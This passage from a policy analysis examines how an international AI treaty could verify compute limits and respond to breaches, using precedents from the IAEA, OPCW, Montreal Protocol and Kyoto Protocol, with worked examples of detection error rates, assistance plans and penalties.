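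He judges South Korea generously on obstruction. The country was within its rights to refuse the two visits, which the agency had requested as a voluntary "transparency measure". But Goldschmidt's *Safeguards Noncompliance* lists South Korea, Iran and North Korea as countries where denied access or refused samples pointed to undeclared work.

Carlson and Goldschmidt disagree less than it first seems. Carlson wants written guidelines to keep the Board consistent, and Goldschmidt accepts that South Korea required no action from the Security Council. Goldschmidt thinks the Board should have found both states in non-compliance, praised their cooperation and sent the cases to the Council "for information purposes only", as it had done with Libya in March 2004. This seems the better course, because the state is treated leniently and the violation stays on the record. The risk is that governments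 may be less willing to disclose violations themselves, as South Korea did with its enrichment work, if disclosure leads straight to the Council, even for information only.

Egypt's case shows what can happen without a formal finding. By 2006 Egypt had handed over more undeclared material, and in 2007 and 2008 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium whose source they could not identify. Goldschmidt (2009) complains in *The IAEA Reports on Egypt* that the agency did not promptly tell the Board about either. The agency's safeguards report for 2008 described the original issues as "no longer outstanding" without explaining how Egypt had resolved them. Goldschmidt saw no evidence that Egypt had set out to deceive anyone, but he objected that outsiders had no means of checking.

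Small breaches would be common under an AI treaty. A company might exceed a compute threshold by 5 per cent, or forget to register a rack of chips. Parties could agree in advance on conditions for leniency, for instance that the excess was small, the company reported it promptly and inspectors saw the model deleted. Otherwise the treaty body would have to decide case by case how leniently to treat American and Chinese partners, and some would see each decision as favouritism.

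### Ambiguous evidence from a data centre

Evidence about AI training would often be less direct than the uranium that inspectors could weigh in South Korea. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how a country uses its AI chips. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like electricity use. The others are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Many of the technical tools still needed to be built or tested when the paper appeared.

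Inspectors can wrongly suspect an honest company even when their sensors work. They could estimate a cluster's total operations from its power use, but they would have to assume how efficiently it runs. For example, a cluster of ten thousand chips running at 40 per cent of capacity performs 10^25 operations in 29 days. Inspectors who assumed 50 per cent would estimate 1.25 × 10^25, which is 2.5 × 10^24 more than the company's accurate records would show. That discrepancy is two and a half times the level at which the draft treaties ban a training run.

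Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors use a realistic estimate of the best achievable efficiency, and perhaps help the company reach it. Rivals would be reluctant to give that help, since it would make the other side's chips more productive.

Confidentiality makes interpretation even harder. To protect trade secrets, a compliance test might output only "pass" or "fail". If delegates learned only that a cluster had failed, they could not tell a serious violation from a bookkeeping error, whereas the IAEA Board could at least debate specific dates and quantities of nuclear material.

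Baker and colleagues propose a series of increasingly burdensome responses to ambiguous evidence. The treaty body would first ask for clarification. It could then investigate the suspicious site more closely by interviewing more staff or checking a larger sample of chips. If doubts remained, it could ask for more intrusive checks, such as tests that reveal more than a pass or fail result, or direct inspection of the company's code.

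In an extreme case, the treaty body could demand that the state shut down some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation. This would stop any violation on those clusters, but not on hidden ones. The last option is to impose a partial penalty without full proof, to deter states from committing several doubtful violations that add up to a serious one. One objection is that some of the penalized states would be innocent.

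### Company, customer or government

Even when the treaty body is certain that a forbidden training run took place, it may not know who was responsible. A customer could have rented the chips by lying about what they were for. The cloud company that owns the chips could have ignored signs of the run, or the government could have ordered it.

Baker and colleagues would use reporting duties to help determine whom to suspect. A cloud company can normally spot misuse of its own machines sooner than an international inspector can, as can a government with misuse on its territory. If the cloud company reports a customer, suspicion falls on the customer, but if it fails to report a run it should have noticed, the company itself comes under suspicion, as would a government that failed to report.

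This gives everyone in the chain a reason to speak up early. But silence is good evidence of guilt only if the silent party could see what was happening. Some of the chip security features that Baker and colleagues discuss are meant to let customers run programs without the cloud company seeing them. A treaty that relied on reporting duties would have to specify what cloud companies must be able to see, such as how many chips a customer uses and for how long.

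South Korea's government also said it had known nothing. It told inspectors that only the president of the state research institute had authorised the laser experiments, which involved about 14 scientists. The Board never ruled on that claim and didn't need to, because the state was obliged to declare nuclear material regardless of which officials knew about it. An AI treaty could likewise make governments responsible for accurately declaring chips and training runs. The treaty body could then establish a reporting failure without first deciding who had ordered the run, and consider intent later, when it chooses a response.

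### One alarm among a thousand sites

Suppose a treaty body monitors 1,000 data centres, 5 of which are breaking the rules. Its test flags 90 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 2 per cent of compliant sites. On average, it flags 4.5 of the 5 violators and 19.9 of the 995 compliant sites, about 24 in all.

Chance that a flagged site is a violator = 4.5 ÷ (4.5 + 19.9) ≈ 18 per cent

The test wrongly flags only 2 per cent of innocent sites, but innocent sites so outnumber guilty ones that about four-fifths of the sites it flags are innocent. If the treaty body referred all 24 flagged sites to the Security Council, about 20 of the cases would prove unfounded. A permanent member that wanted to protect a real violator could then cite those cases in its defence.

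A repeat test makes the finding of a violation much more reliable. If inspectors check the 24 flagged sites with a different method that has the same error rates, about 4 violators and 0.4 innocent sites fail again, so a site that fails twice is a violator about 91 per cent of the time. This is just above the 90 per cent confidence that Baker and colleagues mention as a level inspectors might accept. However, requiring two failures means that, on average, one of the five violators goes undetected.

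The calculation works only if the two tests' errors have unrelated causes. If both tests use the same wrong estimate of a cluster's efficiency, the same innocent companies will fail both. A power reading followed by staff interviews therefore provides stronger evidence than two power readings.

Prior evidence matters as much as the test. If intelligence already suggests a one-in-three chance that a state is cheating at a particular site, a single failed test raises that chance to about 96 per cent. One failed test may therefore be enough for a referral when the site was already under suspicion for other reasons, but it is weak grounds for one when it comes from routine screening.

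Repeating a test takes time, however. In South Korea, almost six years passed between the first suspicious particles and their confirmation, whereas a large cluster can exceed the drafts' training limit in days. A short pause would stop the cluster from training while the test is repeated. Baker and colleagues put the rent for one H100 chip at $2 an hour, so idling ten thousand of them for five days would cost about $2.4 million. Pausing 20 clusters of that size that turned out to be compliant would cost $48 million, which the parties could agree to refund. The largest companies have far more chips than that and would worry more about losing ground to competitors than about the rent.

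A government might also refuse the pause or the follow-up test. Under a clause like the IAEA's paragraph 19, the treaty body could then refer the case because it was unable to verify compliance, without having to claim that the original alarm was correct.

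## Technical assistance and capacity-building as a first response

Sanctions will not produce a chip registry if a government employs nobody who can count its AI chips. Environmental treaties usually respond to non-compliance with assistance first, but the fullest draft AI treaty, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists four responses to a violation and does not include assistance.

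### Do states break treaties on purpose?

In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes make the best-known case for assistance. They argue that states seldom set out to break a treaty, and that most apparent breaches come from unclear rules, weak administration or the slow pace of social and economic change.

Unclear rules leave room for honest disagreement. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed certain radars only on the periphery of each side's territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from its border, and it was debatable whether they complied. A compute threshold would raise similar disputes. *International Agreements on AI Safety* notes that researchers disagree about whether to count only a model's initial training or its later refinement and use as well. If a company spends 9 × 10^23 operations on initial training and 3 × 10^23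 on refinement, whether it complies with a limit of 10^24 depends on which operations count.

Weak administration matters most when a treaty aims to change what private companies and citizens do. Any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but cutting sulphur pollution takes laws, officials and money. Four years after states signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had fully reported their use of ozone-depleting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Most of the others were developing countries that couldn't collect the data without help. Industries also take years to change, so a state on course to comply can look like a violator early on.

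Chayes and Chayes consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect. They admit that nobody can measure how well states comply with treaties in general. They adopt the view that states tend to comply as a working assumption because it is useful for improving treaties.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accept that compliance is high but think this proves little, because states choose treaties that they will find easy to keep. For example, SALT II, the 1979 US-Soviet arms treaty, would have let the two arsenals grow by 50 to 70 per cent. Downs and his co-authors compare states to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but still plays few wrong notes because it has switched to easier music.

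They call the gap between what a treaty requires and what states would have done anyway its "depth". In their model, two countries agree to cut tariffs, and if one cheats, the other suspends the deal for a number of periods, T. Each country values a benefit in the next period at 95 per cent of the same benefit now. Cheating doesn't pay as long as:

one-off gain from cheating < treaty's benefit per period × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95^T)

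The sum in brackets never exceeds 19, however long the suspension lasts. For a 5 per cent tariff cut, a suspension of two periods is enough to deter cheating. But as the cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the treaty's benefits, so even a permanent suspension can't sustain a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

A treaty that capped training at 10^24 FLOP would be very deep, because leading companies already use more than that. The tariff model may even be too optimistic for AI, because it assumes that the victim can still hurt the cheater afterwards. A state that gained a lasting military lead from a secret training project might not care whether its rival suspended the treaty.

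The Washington Naval Treaty, which the main naval powers signed in 1922, required that kind of sacrifice. Downs and colleagues describe it as the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000. A Japanese cruiser and an Italian one were each 20 per cent larger than announced. These governments all had the expertise to measure their ships, so technical assistance would not have prevented the violations.

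The treaties that eliminated intermediate-range missiles and cut strategic arsenals around the end of the Cold War are counterexamples, because they were deep and had no formal penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet system was collapsing at the time, so the cuts may have been shallower than they looked.

Downs and colleagues have the better argument about the United States and China, because both countries could count their chips if they wanted to and both have much to gain from cheating. The Chayes view fits the many countries that might host a data centre without having their own AI industry. It also applies to some extent to the leading powers. Chayes and Chayes point out that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme bought from suppliers in the United States and West Germany, whose governments were presumably among the most willing and able to control such exports.

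### How the ozone treaty handles a breach

Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Non-compliance procedure* (1998), any party to the Montreal Protocol can start a case against another by submitting its doubts with supporting evidence. The Secretariat can also start one if it notices a possible breach while preparing its reports. A party can report itself if it has made its best efforts in good faith and still can't comply.

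When one party complains about another, the secretariat forwards the complaint within two weeks. The accused state has three months to reply, compared with five days in the most complete draft AI treaty. The case reaches the Implementation Committee within six months of the complaint.

The Montreal Protocol's Implementation Committee has ten members, elected by all the parties for two years, and normally meets twice a year. It tries to establish what happened and why, but can gather information inside a country only at that country's invitation. It also keeps in touch with the Multilateral Fund, which pays for developing countries' efforts to comply. The committee then recommends measures to the Meeting of the Parties, which decides. A state involved in a case can join the discussion but can't help write or adopt the recommendation. The draft AI treaty has no such safeguard for its two-member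 council.

The Ozone Secretariat's *Indicative list of measures that might be taken* has three entries:

- assistance, including money, technology, training and help with collecting data;
- cautions;
- suspension of specific rights and privileges under the Protocol, for instance in trade or funding.

Much of the Committee's work is about data. In 2025 Armenia asked to revise its 2020–2022 baseline figures for hydrofluorocarbon use, but the Committee judged the country's evidence insufficient, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *List of implementation committee recommendations*.

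### Russia and the CFC factories

In May 1995 Russia warned that it could not meet the 1 January 1996 deadline for ending its production and use of CFCs and several other chemicals. It wanted up to five more years, financial help and no new limits on its exports. Werksman (1996) explains in *Compliance and Transition* that Russia had met its earlier targets mainly because its industry had collapsed. The Committee treated the warning as a self-report, although Russia had not called it one.

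Werksman considers Russia unable to comply rather than unwilling, since an unwilling state could have given notice and left the Montreal Protocol. But he notes that Russia would have lost export markets by leaving, and that its weak economy depended on the goodwill of countries that supported the Protocol. Russia therefore had reasons to stay even if it cared little about the ozone layer.

In December 1995 the parties to the Montreal Protocol combined help for Russia with export restrictions. Russia objected that they had to try mild measures before harsh ones, and demanded a vote. The Meeting adopted the decision anyway, on the view that a single objection did not prevent consensus. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision VII/18*, Russia had to report its progress every year, and funders were to hold back money while it had unsettled questions with the Committee.

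Russia was too industrialised to qualify for the Multilateral Fund, so the money came from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund for environmental projects. The Facility approved $60 million in 1996 and spent about $52 million, according to the World Bank's *Implementation Completion Report* (2004). Russian companies added $24 million. The Facility divided the grant into three instalments and required confirmation that Russia had satisfactorily answered the Committee's questions before it released the second.

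Most of this money helped manufacturers of aerosols and refrigerators stop using CFCs, but they were reluctant to switch while CFCs remained cheap. The World Bank therefore organised a separate scheme to pay CFC producers to shut down. edie's *Donors commit funds to close Russia's CFC factories* reported that ten donor countries pledged $19 million, in addition to $10 million from the Facility. In 1998 the parties also recorded dated targets for Russia and warned that they would consider suspending some of its privileges if it missed them, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision X/26*.

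Russia missed its targets for 1999 and 2000. Its output of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by the damage they do, doubled from about 14,000 tonnes in 1998 to 29,000 in 2000, perhaps because producers were stockpiling before the closure. Production then stopped. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIV/35*, the data for 2001 confirmed a complete phase-out, and the parties commended Russia's efforts while noting the missed targets. The producers were paid only after inspectors had confirmed that the plants were shut, according to edie's *Russia ends production of ozone depleting substances*, and the World Bank was to monitor the sites for five more years.

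Russia thus complied about five years late, after receiving a lot of money with conditions attached. The closure scheme cost about 90 cents per kilogram of annual output. The case is a good model for attaching conditions to aid, but it is weak evidence that aid could persuade a government to give up a lead in AI. Russia got modern factories in return for old ones, and CFCs gave no country a military advantage. Downs and colleagues also cite research suggesting that the original Protocol mostly confirmed cuts that states were already willing to make.

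### Climate plans and weapons smuggling

The Paris Agreement relies even more on persuasion. Under Article 15, a committee of twelve experts works in a "non-adversarial and non-punitive" way. It can open a case when a state fails to submit a climate plan or a mandatory report, and can then talk to the state, help it look for funding or recommend an action plan. It can't penalise a state for missing its emissions target. This suits an agreement in which each state sets its own target. Under an AI treaty, such a committee could follow up on a late chip declaration but could do little about a prohibited training run.

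The assistance work under Security Council Resolution 1540 is a closer match for AI, because it helps governments control private actors. The resolution obliges every UN member to have laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other non-state actors. Many governments had neither the laws nor the officials to enforce them. A Council committee passes their requests for help to states and organisations that might, for instance, draft legislation or train customs officers. The committee can't impose sanctions. It also depends on others to provide the help, so states have no guarantee of the support they may need to meet their obligation.

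### What an AI treaty could offer

Few governments have specialists who could carry out the checks in an AI treaty. In early 2025, *International Agreements on AI Safety* listed AI safety institutes or similar bodies in only six countries and the EU. A treaty body could help the rest in several ways:

- **National law.** Treaty lawyers could supply a model law that lets a regulator make owners declare their chips, enter data centres and stop a training run.
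- **Inspectors.** Local officials would learn to count chips, read power and job records, and interview engineers.
- **A chip registry.** This would record the serial number, owner and location of each advanced chip, so that officials could compare it with customs records and manufacturers' sales.
- **Security for model weights.** The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them gets the model without using the computation that the treaty limits.
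- **Monitoring equipment.** Power meters, network sensors and tamper-evident seals would be too expensive or specialised for some states to buy themselves.
- **Permitted AI services.** Hospitals, schools and companies could use approved models over the internet without the state owning large clusters.

Access to AI services would give states a reason to join the treaty and stay in it, though it would not repair a breach. The IAEA already supports the peaceful use of nuclear energy, and the OPCW does the same for chemistry. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) suggests that AI agreements could similarly provide for sharing safe applications.

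### An undeclared data centre

Suppose a state with no AI regulator joins a treaty that requires it to declare every cluster larger than 16 H100 chips. Another party then notices a data centre there that draws about 6 megawatts and holds 4,000 H100s. A private company owns it and rents the chips to foreign customers. Customs officers had recorded the shipments as ordinary computers, and the government says it did not know about the data centre.

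If each chip can do 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of capacity, the site could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week. It could complete twelve runs of that size in the three months that the Montreal procedure allows for a reply, so the action plan has to start with a freeze.

| Deadline | What the state must do | What the treaty body provides |
|---|---|---|
| Day 2 | Order the company to stop all large jobs and keep its records; admit inspectors | Inspectors, at no charge |
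| Day 14 | Have its officials count the chips alongside the inspectors | Counting tools and on-site training |
| Day 30 | Issue a temporary decree that names a responsible agency and makes owners declare their clusters | A model decree and legal advice |
| Day 90 | Recount the site without help and come within 40 chips (1 per cent) of the inspectors' figure | Registry software, meters and further training |
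| Day 180 | Pass a permanent law and check every other electricity customer above 1 megawatt | Analysts, and a final payment once inspectors confirm the work |

The freeze is the best test of whether a state is unwilling or unable to comply. Stopping a data centre takes no knowledge of chips, since the government can send the police or have the electricity company cut the power. A state that fails the recount on day 90 may need more training, but if the machines are still running on day 3 and inspectors have not been let in, lack of expertise can't be the reason. Other signs of unwillingness are chips that leave the building before the count and job records that disappear. A state's claim that it is unable to comply also becomes less believable as help becomes available, especially if it turns down free help.

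Some cases would still be hard to classify. The government might give the order sincerely, but the army, which secretly owns the site, might ignore it. The government would then be unable to comply, but training would not solve the problem. The treaty body should respond as it would to a refusal, because the danger from the site is the same.

A leading AI power could hardly claim not to know how to count chips, but it could more plausibly claim to lack the legal authority to stop a company, as the United States might without new legislation. The treaty body could set a deadline for passing the law. But governments don't always control their legislatures, so a missed deadline would be weaker evidence of a government's intentions than a refusal to admit inspectors.

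### Rewarding cheats and spreading the technology

States that complied at their own expense may resent paying to help one that didn't. Developing countries worried that Russia and its neighbours would use up the Global Environment Facility's money while failing to pay their share into the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund, to which Russia owed more than $54 million. Werksman reports that the Facility put further ozone projects on hold while it reviewed who should be eligible.

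A treaty body could reduce this resentment by offering every party the same basic help before any breach occurs. It could also give better terms to states that report their own breaches. As with the Russian factories, it could pay for the most important steps only after inspectors have confirmed them. If it compensates owners for closing a data centre, it should base the sum on the number of chips there before the case began, so that owners have no reason to install more.

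Recipients can also misuse the help. One Russian maker of medical aerosols accepted new equipment from the ozone project but kept using the banned propellant with it, and the World Bank team thought at least part of the money could be recovered from the Russian government. In a worse case, India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

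The most dangerous form of AI assistance would be supplying chips, because the same hardware can run a hospital's software or contribute to a forbidden training run. Remote access is safer because the supplier keeps the hardware, can monitor for suspicious use and can cut off a customer. However, a customer could still use a model's answers to train its own model.

Even help with enforcement could undermine the treaty. Teaching officials what the sensors detect also teaches them what the sensors miss, and security that protects model weights from thieves can also keep inspectors out. A chip registry would give a foreign military a list of targets, which is a serious drawback under a draft treaty that allows attacks on AI facilities as a last resort. Some governments might refuse to compile a registry for that reason, even if they had no forbidden training runs to hide. The treaty body could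 offer to keep the exact addresses sealed until it had grounds for an inspection, but its inspectors would then find random checks of the registry harder.

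## Penalties the treaty body and its members can apply themselves

When a government turns down help or ignores a deadline, the other parties can penalize it without asking the Security Council. The treaty body can withdraw rights and benefits that the treaty created. Individual governments can stop trading with the violator or suspend some of their own commitments to it. Such penalties work on governments that value what they would lose, but several treaties have threatened violators with the loss of things they could do without.

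### Syria loses its vote

Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*, lets the parties suspend a state's rights. The OPCW's Executive Council first asks the state to correct the problem by a deadline. If the state misses it, the Council can recommend a suspension to the conference of all the parties, which decides. The suspension lasts until the state complies with the Convention. The article also covers joint measures by the parties and referral to the Security Council.

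In April 2020 OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had attacked the town of Ltamenah three times in March 2017, twice with sarin and once with chlorine. That July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons used and the sites linked to them, declare any other chemical weapons it still had, and clear up the gaps in its original declaration, but Syria did none of these things.

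Russia had already vetoed sanctions over Syria's chemical weapons in the Security Council, but it had no veto at the OPCW. On 21 April 2021 the conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights (DW, *Syria stripped of voting rights by chemical weapons watchdog*). The motion needed two-thirds of the votes cast, or 68. The OPCW had never before suspended a member's rights (Quinn and Masterson, 2021, *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*).

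The OPCW decision *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021) barred Syria from voting, standing for election to the Executive Council or holding office in the organisation. Syria could still attend meetings and submit documents, and it kept all its obligations. This was a mild penalty for using nerve gas, and it came four years after the attacks.

The conference promised to restore the rights once the Director-General reported that Syria had completed all three tasks, but in November 2023 he reported that it had completed none. The conference then recommended, in the OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2023), that all parties stop supplying Syria with listed chemical ingredients and with equipment that could make weapons. According to the OPCW (2023), this was the first use of the Convention's clause on collective measures. The measures were only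 recommended, and each party would carry them out under its own laws, but the Director-General was to report every year on which parties had sent Syria chemicals that the Convention controls. A similar yearly report on who had sold AI chips to a violator would be inexpensive to produce and would embarrass the sellers it named.

Neither step changed the behaviour of Bashar al-Assad's government. Rebels overthrew it in December 2024, and the new authorities let inspectors into sites and gave them documents. The strict condition for restoring Syria's rights then became a problem, because it made a cooperative government answer for weapons its predecessor had hidden. In November 2025 the conference let the Executive Council restore the rights "taking into account any progress made", and said that this set no precedent (OPCW, *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic*,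 2025). The Council restored them by consensus on 9 July 2026. Ten days earlier, 19 of the 26 questions about Syria's declaration were still open, according to Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights*.

An AI treaty could avoid this problem by tying restoration to steps a government can take immediately, such as admitting inspectors and handing over job records, rather than to resolving questions about old training runs, which might take years.

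A vote on the two-member council in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty would be worth far more, but neither member could lose its vote without its own consent. The parties could make the loss automatic, for instance when a member keeps inspectors out for more than 48 hours. Neither member seems likely to sign such a clause, because it would leave the other to decide alone.

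### North Korea gives up its aid

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, the Board can cut off assistance to a state that fails to correct a violation within a reasonable time. It can also ask for the return of materials and equipment that the agency or its members supplied. If a state persistently violates its obligations and the Board recommends suspension, the General Conference, in which every member sits, can suspend the state's membership rights by a two-thirds majority.

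The Board used its power to suspend assistance in 1994, against North Korea. That May, North Korea began unloading the fuel from a small reactor. Inspectors wanted to set aside certain fuel rods, because later measurements would show whether the country had secretly removed fuel in earlier years. North Korea kept unloading without letting them, and by early June it was too late to set the rods aside. On 10 June the Board suspended all assistance except medical projects, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the Agreement Between the Agency and the Democratic People's Republic* (1994).

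Three days later, North Korea left the IAEA. Its note, which the agency circulated in *The Withdrawal of the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (1994), complained of an "unjust" resolution imposing "sanctions". North Korea's safeguards agreement, the separate treaty that obliges it to accept inspections, stayed in force, but in practice the inspectors lost access. They could look after seals and cameras at the reactor, yet in July North Korea refused to let them into two fuel facilities, and its officials cited the withdrawal as a reason.

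North Korea softened its position after its president met Jimmy Carter, the former US president. In September it offered to allow wider inspections, citing progress in its talks with the United States. The aid evidently mattered much less to it than those talks, and the penalty gave it an excuse to obstruct the inspectors.

The 1994 case still has two useful features for AI. North Korea still had to accept inspections after it left the agency because that duty came from a separate agreement, and AI negotiators could likewise make inspection duties independent of membership. The Board also exempted medical aid from its penalties. A treaty body that cut off a state's access to AI services could let hospitals keep using approved models, although it would have to watch for other users gaining access through hospital accounts.

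### Kyoto's automatic penalty

Member governments chose whether to punish Syria and North Korea. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, left much less to choice. It limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialised countries for 2008 to 2012, and under the compliance rules of the UN's climate body, the UNFCCC, a country that exceeded its limit would automatically have a smaller allowance in the next period:

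tonnes deducted from the next allowance = 1.3 × tonnes over the limit

A country 100 million tonnes over its limit would lose 130 million. It would also have to submit a plan for getting back on course, and it could not sell emission allowances until it regained permission. A panel called the enforcement branch made the finding and had to apply all three consequences. The country could appeal only on the ground that the procedure had been unfair, and the penalty stood unless three-quarters of the parties voting sent the case back.

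On paper this is one of the toughest compliance systems in any treaty, but Canada escaped it by withdrawing. Its emissions were well above its limit when it announced its withdrawal in December 2011. The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012 (United Nations, 2011), sixteen days before the first period ended. Nobody could calculate a country's final excess until years later, when Canada was no longer a party and had no second-period allowance to reduce.

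The Kyoto Protocol had no fines. Maclean's' *Canada out of Kyoto* reported that leaving saved the country $14 billion in penalties, but that sum is better understood as the cost of buying other countries' spare allowances in order to comply. The environment minister, Peter Kent, described it as money that would go to other countries. Canada was therefore escaping its target as well as the penalty. Its government had said since 2006 that it would not carry out the Protocol, so a bigger multiplier would probably have made no difference.

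A country could also avoid the deduction without leaving the Protocol. Japan and Russia stayed in but refused a limit for the second period, so the enforcement branch would have had nothing to deduct from. The amendment that created the second period entered into force only on 31 December 2020, the day that period ended.

Most countries kept within their Kyoto Protocol limits anyway. *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) found that only nine of the 36 countries that took full part emitted more than they had promised, and that all nine made up the difference through the treaty's trading schemes. But a few months after that paper appeared, the treaty's enforcement body found that Ukraine had failed to comply in the first period and barred it from the carbon markets (Carbon Pulse, *UN bans Ukraine from using its carbon markets*, 2016).

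Kyoto's smaller penalty has the better record. A country that didn't keep proper emissions accounts lost its right to trade in the carbon markets, after a procedure that took about three months. Greece lost the right in April 2008 (Climate Litigation Database, *Non-compliance Procedure of Greece Under The Kyoto Protocol*). Bulgaria lost it in June 2010 (Mondaq, *Three Central And Eastern European Countries Suspended From Kyoto Protocol Carbon Trading*, 2011) and regained it in February 2011 (IISD, 2011). These governments could fix the fault themselves, and some could earn significant sums by selling allowances.

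The 1.3 rule would work badly for AI. Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10^24 operations and a state allows one of 4 × 10^24. The state would forfeit 1.3 × 3 × 10^24, or 3.9 × 10^24 operations. An H100 chip running at 40 per cent of capacity performs about 1.3 × 10^22 operations a year, so the state would have to switch off roughly 310 of them for a year. Renting that many chips for a year at $2 an hour each would cost about $5.4 million, a very small sum for a leading AI company.

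A larger multiplier would correct the size of the penalty, but a dangerous model would remain just as dangerous if its owner trained fewer models afterwards. With carbon dioxide, by contrast, cutting a tonne next year largely makes up for an extra tonne emitted this year.

### Trade bans on outsiders

A country could escape Kyoto's penalty by leaving the treaty, but the Montreal Protocol's trade measures apply to countries outside it. Under Article 4, parties had to ban imports of CFCs from non-parties from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. They later banned imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and aerosols. A non-party could avoid the bans by proving that it followed the protocol's rules.

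Each new member shrank the market that outsiders could still trade with, which made staying out more expensive. South Korea had been building up its own CFC industry but joined in 1992, a decision usually attributed to the threat to its exports. By 2009 every UN member had joined. The bans don't fully explain this, since developing countries also received money for joining and industry had found affordable substitutes.

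The parties also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. In 1993 they decided that this was not feasible, because customs officers can't tell from a circuit board whether it was cleaned with CFCs.

### Certified and uncertified countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would face the circuit-board problem on a much larger scale. It would certify whole countries by checking whether each country's regulator holds its AI companies to agreed minimum standards. The regulator, rather than foreign inspectors, would normally deal with the companies, which should make it easier for the leading countries to protect their trade secrets.

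Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains use AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to uncertified countries. A country that lost its certificate would therefore lose customers and suppliers at the same time, under laws the other countries had already passed.

The best idea in Trager and colleagues' proposal is that, after a transition period, a state would have to enforce the bans to keep its own certificate. Ordinarily, each government hopes that others will bear the cost of sanctions. Under this condition, a government that kept trading with the violator would risk exclusion itself, and states could avoid enforcing the rules only by organising collectively.

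The chip ban looks workable, but the import ban would be much harder to enforce. A customs officer can't tell whether an engineer in an uncertified country used a forbidden model to design a gearbox, and AI has now played some part in making a great many goods. The parties would probably have to settle for banning only AI services from uncertified countries and products that run those countries' models.

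The scheme covers only civilian AI, and excludes systems built under a state's direct authority for its military or intelligence services. Trager and colleagues argue that private companies do most frontier development and that limits on military AI will take longer to agree. But with this exclusion, a government could move a forbidden training run into a defence laboratory and keep its certificate.

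One of their models is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering and lists countries that fail to follow them. Banks treat customers from listed countries with suspicion, so small states work hard to get off the list. Large states are harder to list. In February 2023 the Task Force suspended Russia's membership over the invasion of Ukraine but did not add Russia to its blacklist, although Ukraine had asked it to. Decertifying the United States or China would be harder still, because every other member would have to restrict trade with one of the world's two largest economies.

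### What each government may do under general law

Governments can also use remedies that already exist in international law, even if the AI treaty doesn't mention them. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may suspend a treaty in response to a "material breach", which means that another state has repudiated the treaty without justification or violated a provision essential to its purpose. The United States has not joined the Vienna Convention but accepts much of it as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty.

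Under the article, the other parties to a treaty with many members can unanimously suspend or end it, either between themselves and the violator or among all parties. A state that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator. If one state's breach "radically changes the position of every party", any innocent party can suspend its own obligations towards every party. Lawyers usually give disarmament as the example, because a state that keeps its promise to disarm is in danger once a rival rearms. A limit on AI training would probably qualify for the same reason.

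The treaty that limited tanks, aircraft and other conventional forces in Europe shows how a partial suspension can work. Russia stopped implementing the treaty in 2007. In 2011 the United States stopped sending Russia military data and accepting Russian inspectors, and its NATO allies took similar steps, but they kept applying the treaty to one another. This limited response preserved most of the treaty, but Russia did not resume implementing it.

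A full suspension would be riskier for AI because, like withdrawal, it would free both leading powers to resume the race. Article 60 lets a treaty set its own rules on breach, so negotiators could let an injured state withhold data and technical cooperation while the training limits stay in force for as long as possible.

Countermeasures go further. They let a state break an unrelated obligation to the violator, for instance under an aviation or investment agreement, to make it stop. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility attach several conditions:

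- The state must first call on the violator to comply, give notice and offer to negotiate, though it can take urgent steps to protect its rights.
- The measures must be proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible.
- They must not involve force or violate fundamental human rights.
- They must end when the violator complies.

The standard test of whether a penalty is proportionate comes from a 1978 airline dispute. France stopped Pan Am from switching its passengers to a smaller aircraft in London on the way to Paris. In response, the United States prepared to bar Air France from flying to Los Angeles, which arbitrators later accepted as not clearly disproportionate. The arbitrators could compare one airline's flights with another's. It is much harder to judge what would be proportionate to a secret training run that may have produced a dangerous model.

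A state that takes countermeasures also does so at its own risk, because it will have broken the law itself if the accused state turns out to have complied. A non-compliance finding by the treaty body would reduce that risk.

A state can often stop chip sales without special legal justification, since it generally has no duty to sell advanced chips to anyone. International lawyers call an unfriendly but lawful act like this retorsion. However, members of the World Trade Organization have promised not to ban exports to one another, with an exception for essential security interests. The parties to an AI treaty could remove much of the legal doubt by agreeing in advance that chip bans against a violator are permissible.

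### Chips, cloud access and hardware

The main penalties specific to AI differ in how soon they would hurt and in what they would leave behind.

| Penalty | When it would start to hurt | What the violator keeps |
|---|---|---|
| No new AI chips | Months, as demand outgrows the existing stock | Every chip it already has |
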